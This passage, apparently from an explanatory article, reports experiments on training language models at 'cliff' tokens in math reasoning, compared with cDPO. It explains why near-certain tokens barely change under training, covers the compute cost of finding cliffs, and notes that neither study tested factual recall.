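Training on uncertain cliffs matched cDPO on GSM8K and beat it on MATH500 while using less than 1% as many token positions, though cDPO did better on GSM1K. Training on deterministic cliffs, where the model gives the token a probability above 99%, left accuracy almost unchanged. It lowered the average probability of these tokens by at most 0.06 percentage points, compared with up to 4.99 points for uncertain cliffs.

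Ko and colleagues conclude that a near-certain choice is hard to change by training. In the Mars example, if training triples the probability of "It" relative to "Three", then in the spread-out case "Three" falls from 0.60 to 0.38 and "It" becomes the top choice. In the confident case, "Three" falls only from 0.98 to 0.96, so greedy decoding still produces "Three".

The lack of improvement may have a simpler explanation, though. If the deterministic cliffs are mostly sampling noise, many of these tokens were never errors, and making them less likely would not have helped. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well training would correct confident factual errors such as "24".

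Finding cliffs also takes a lot of processor time. The rollouts for 700 GSM1K answers took 392 hours. At that rate, one answer to each of the 7,473 GSM8K training problems would take about 4,200 hours per model. This search is needed only once, whereas a live intervention slows down every answer.

Neither study trained on factual questions. Both methods need problems with known answers, and they work by making the model more likely to take a better step that it can already continue from. Training on one forgotten name might teach the model that name, but there is no evidence that it would help the model recall others.
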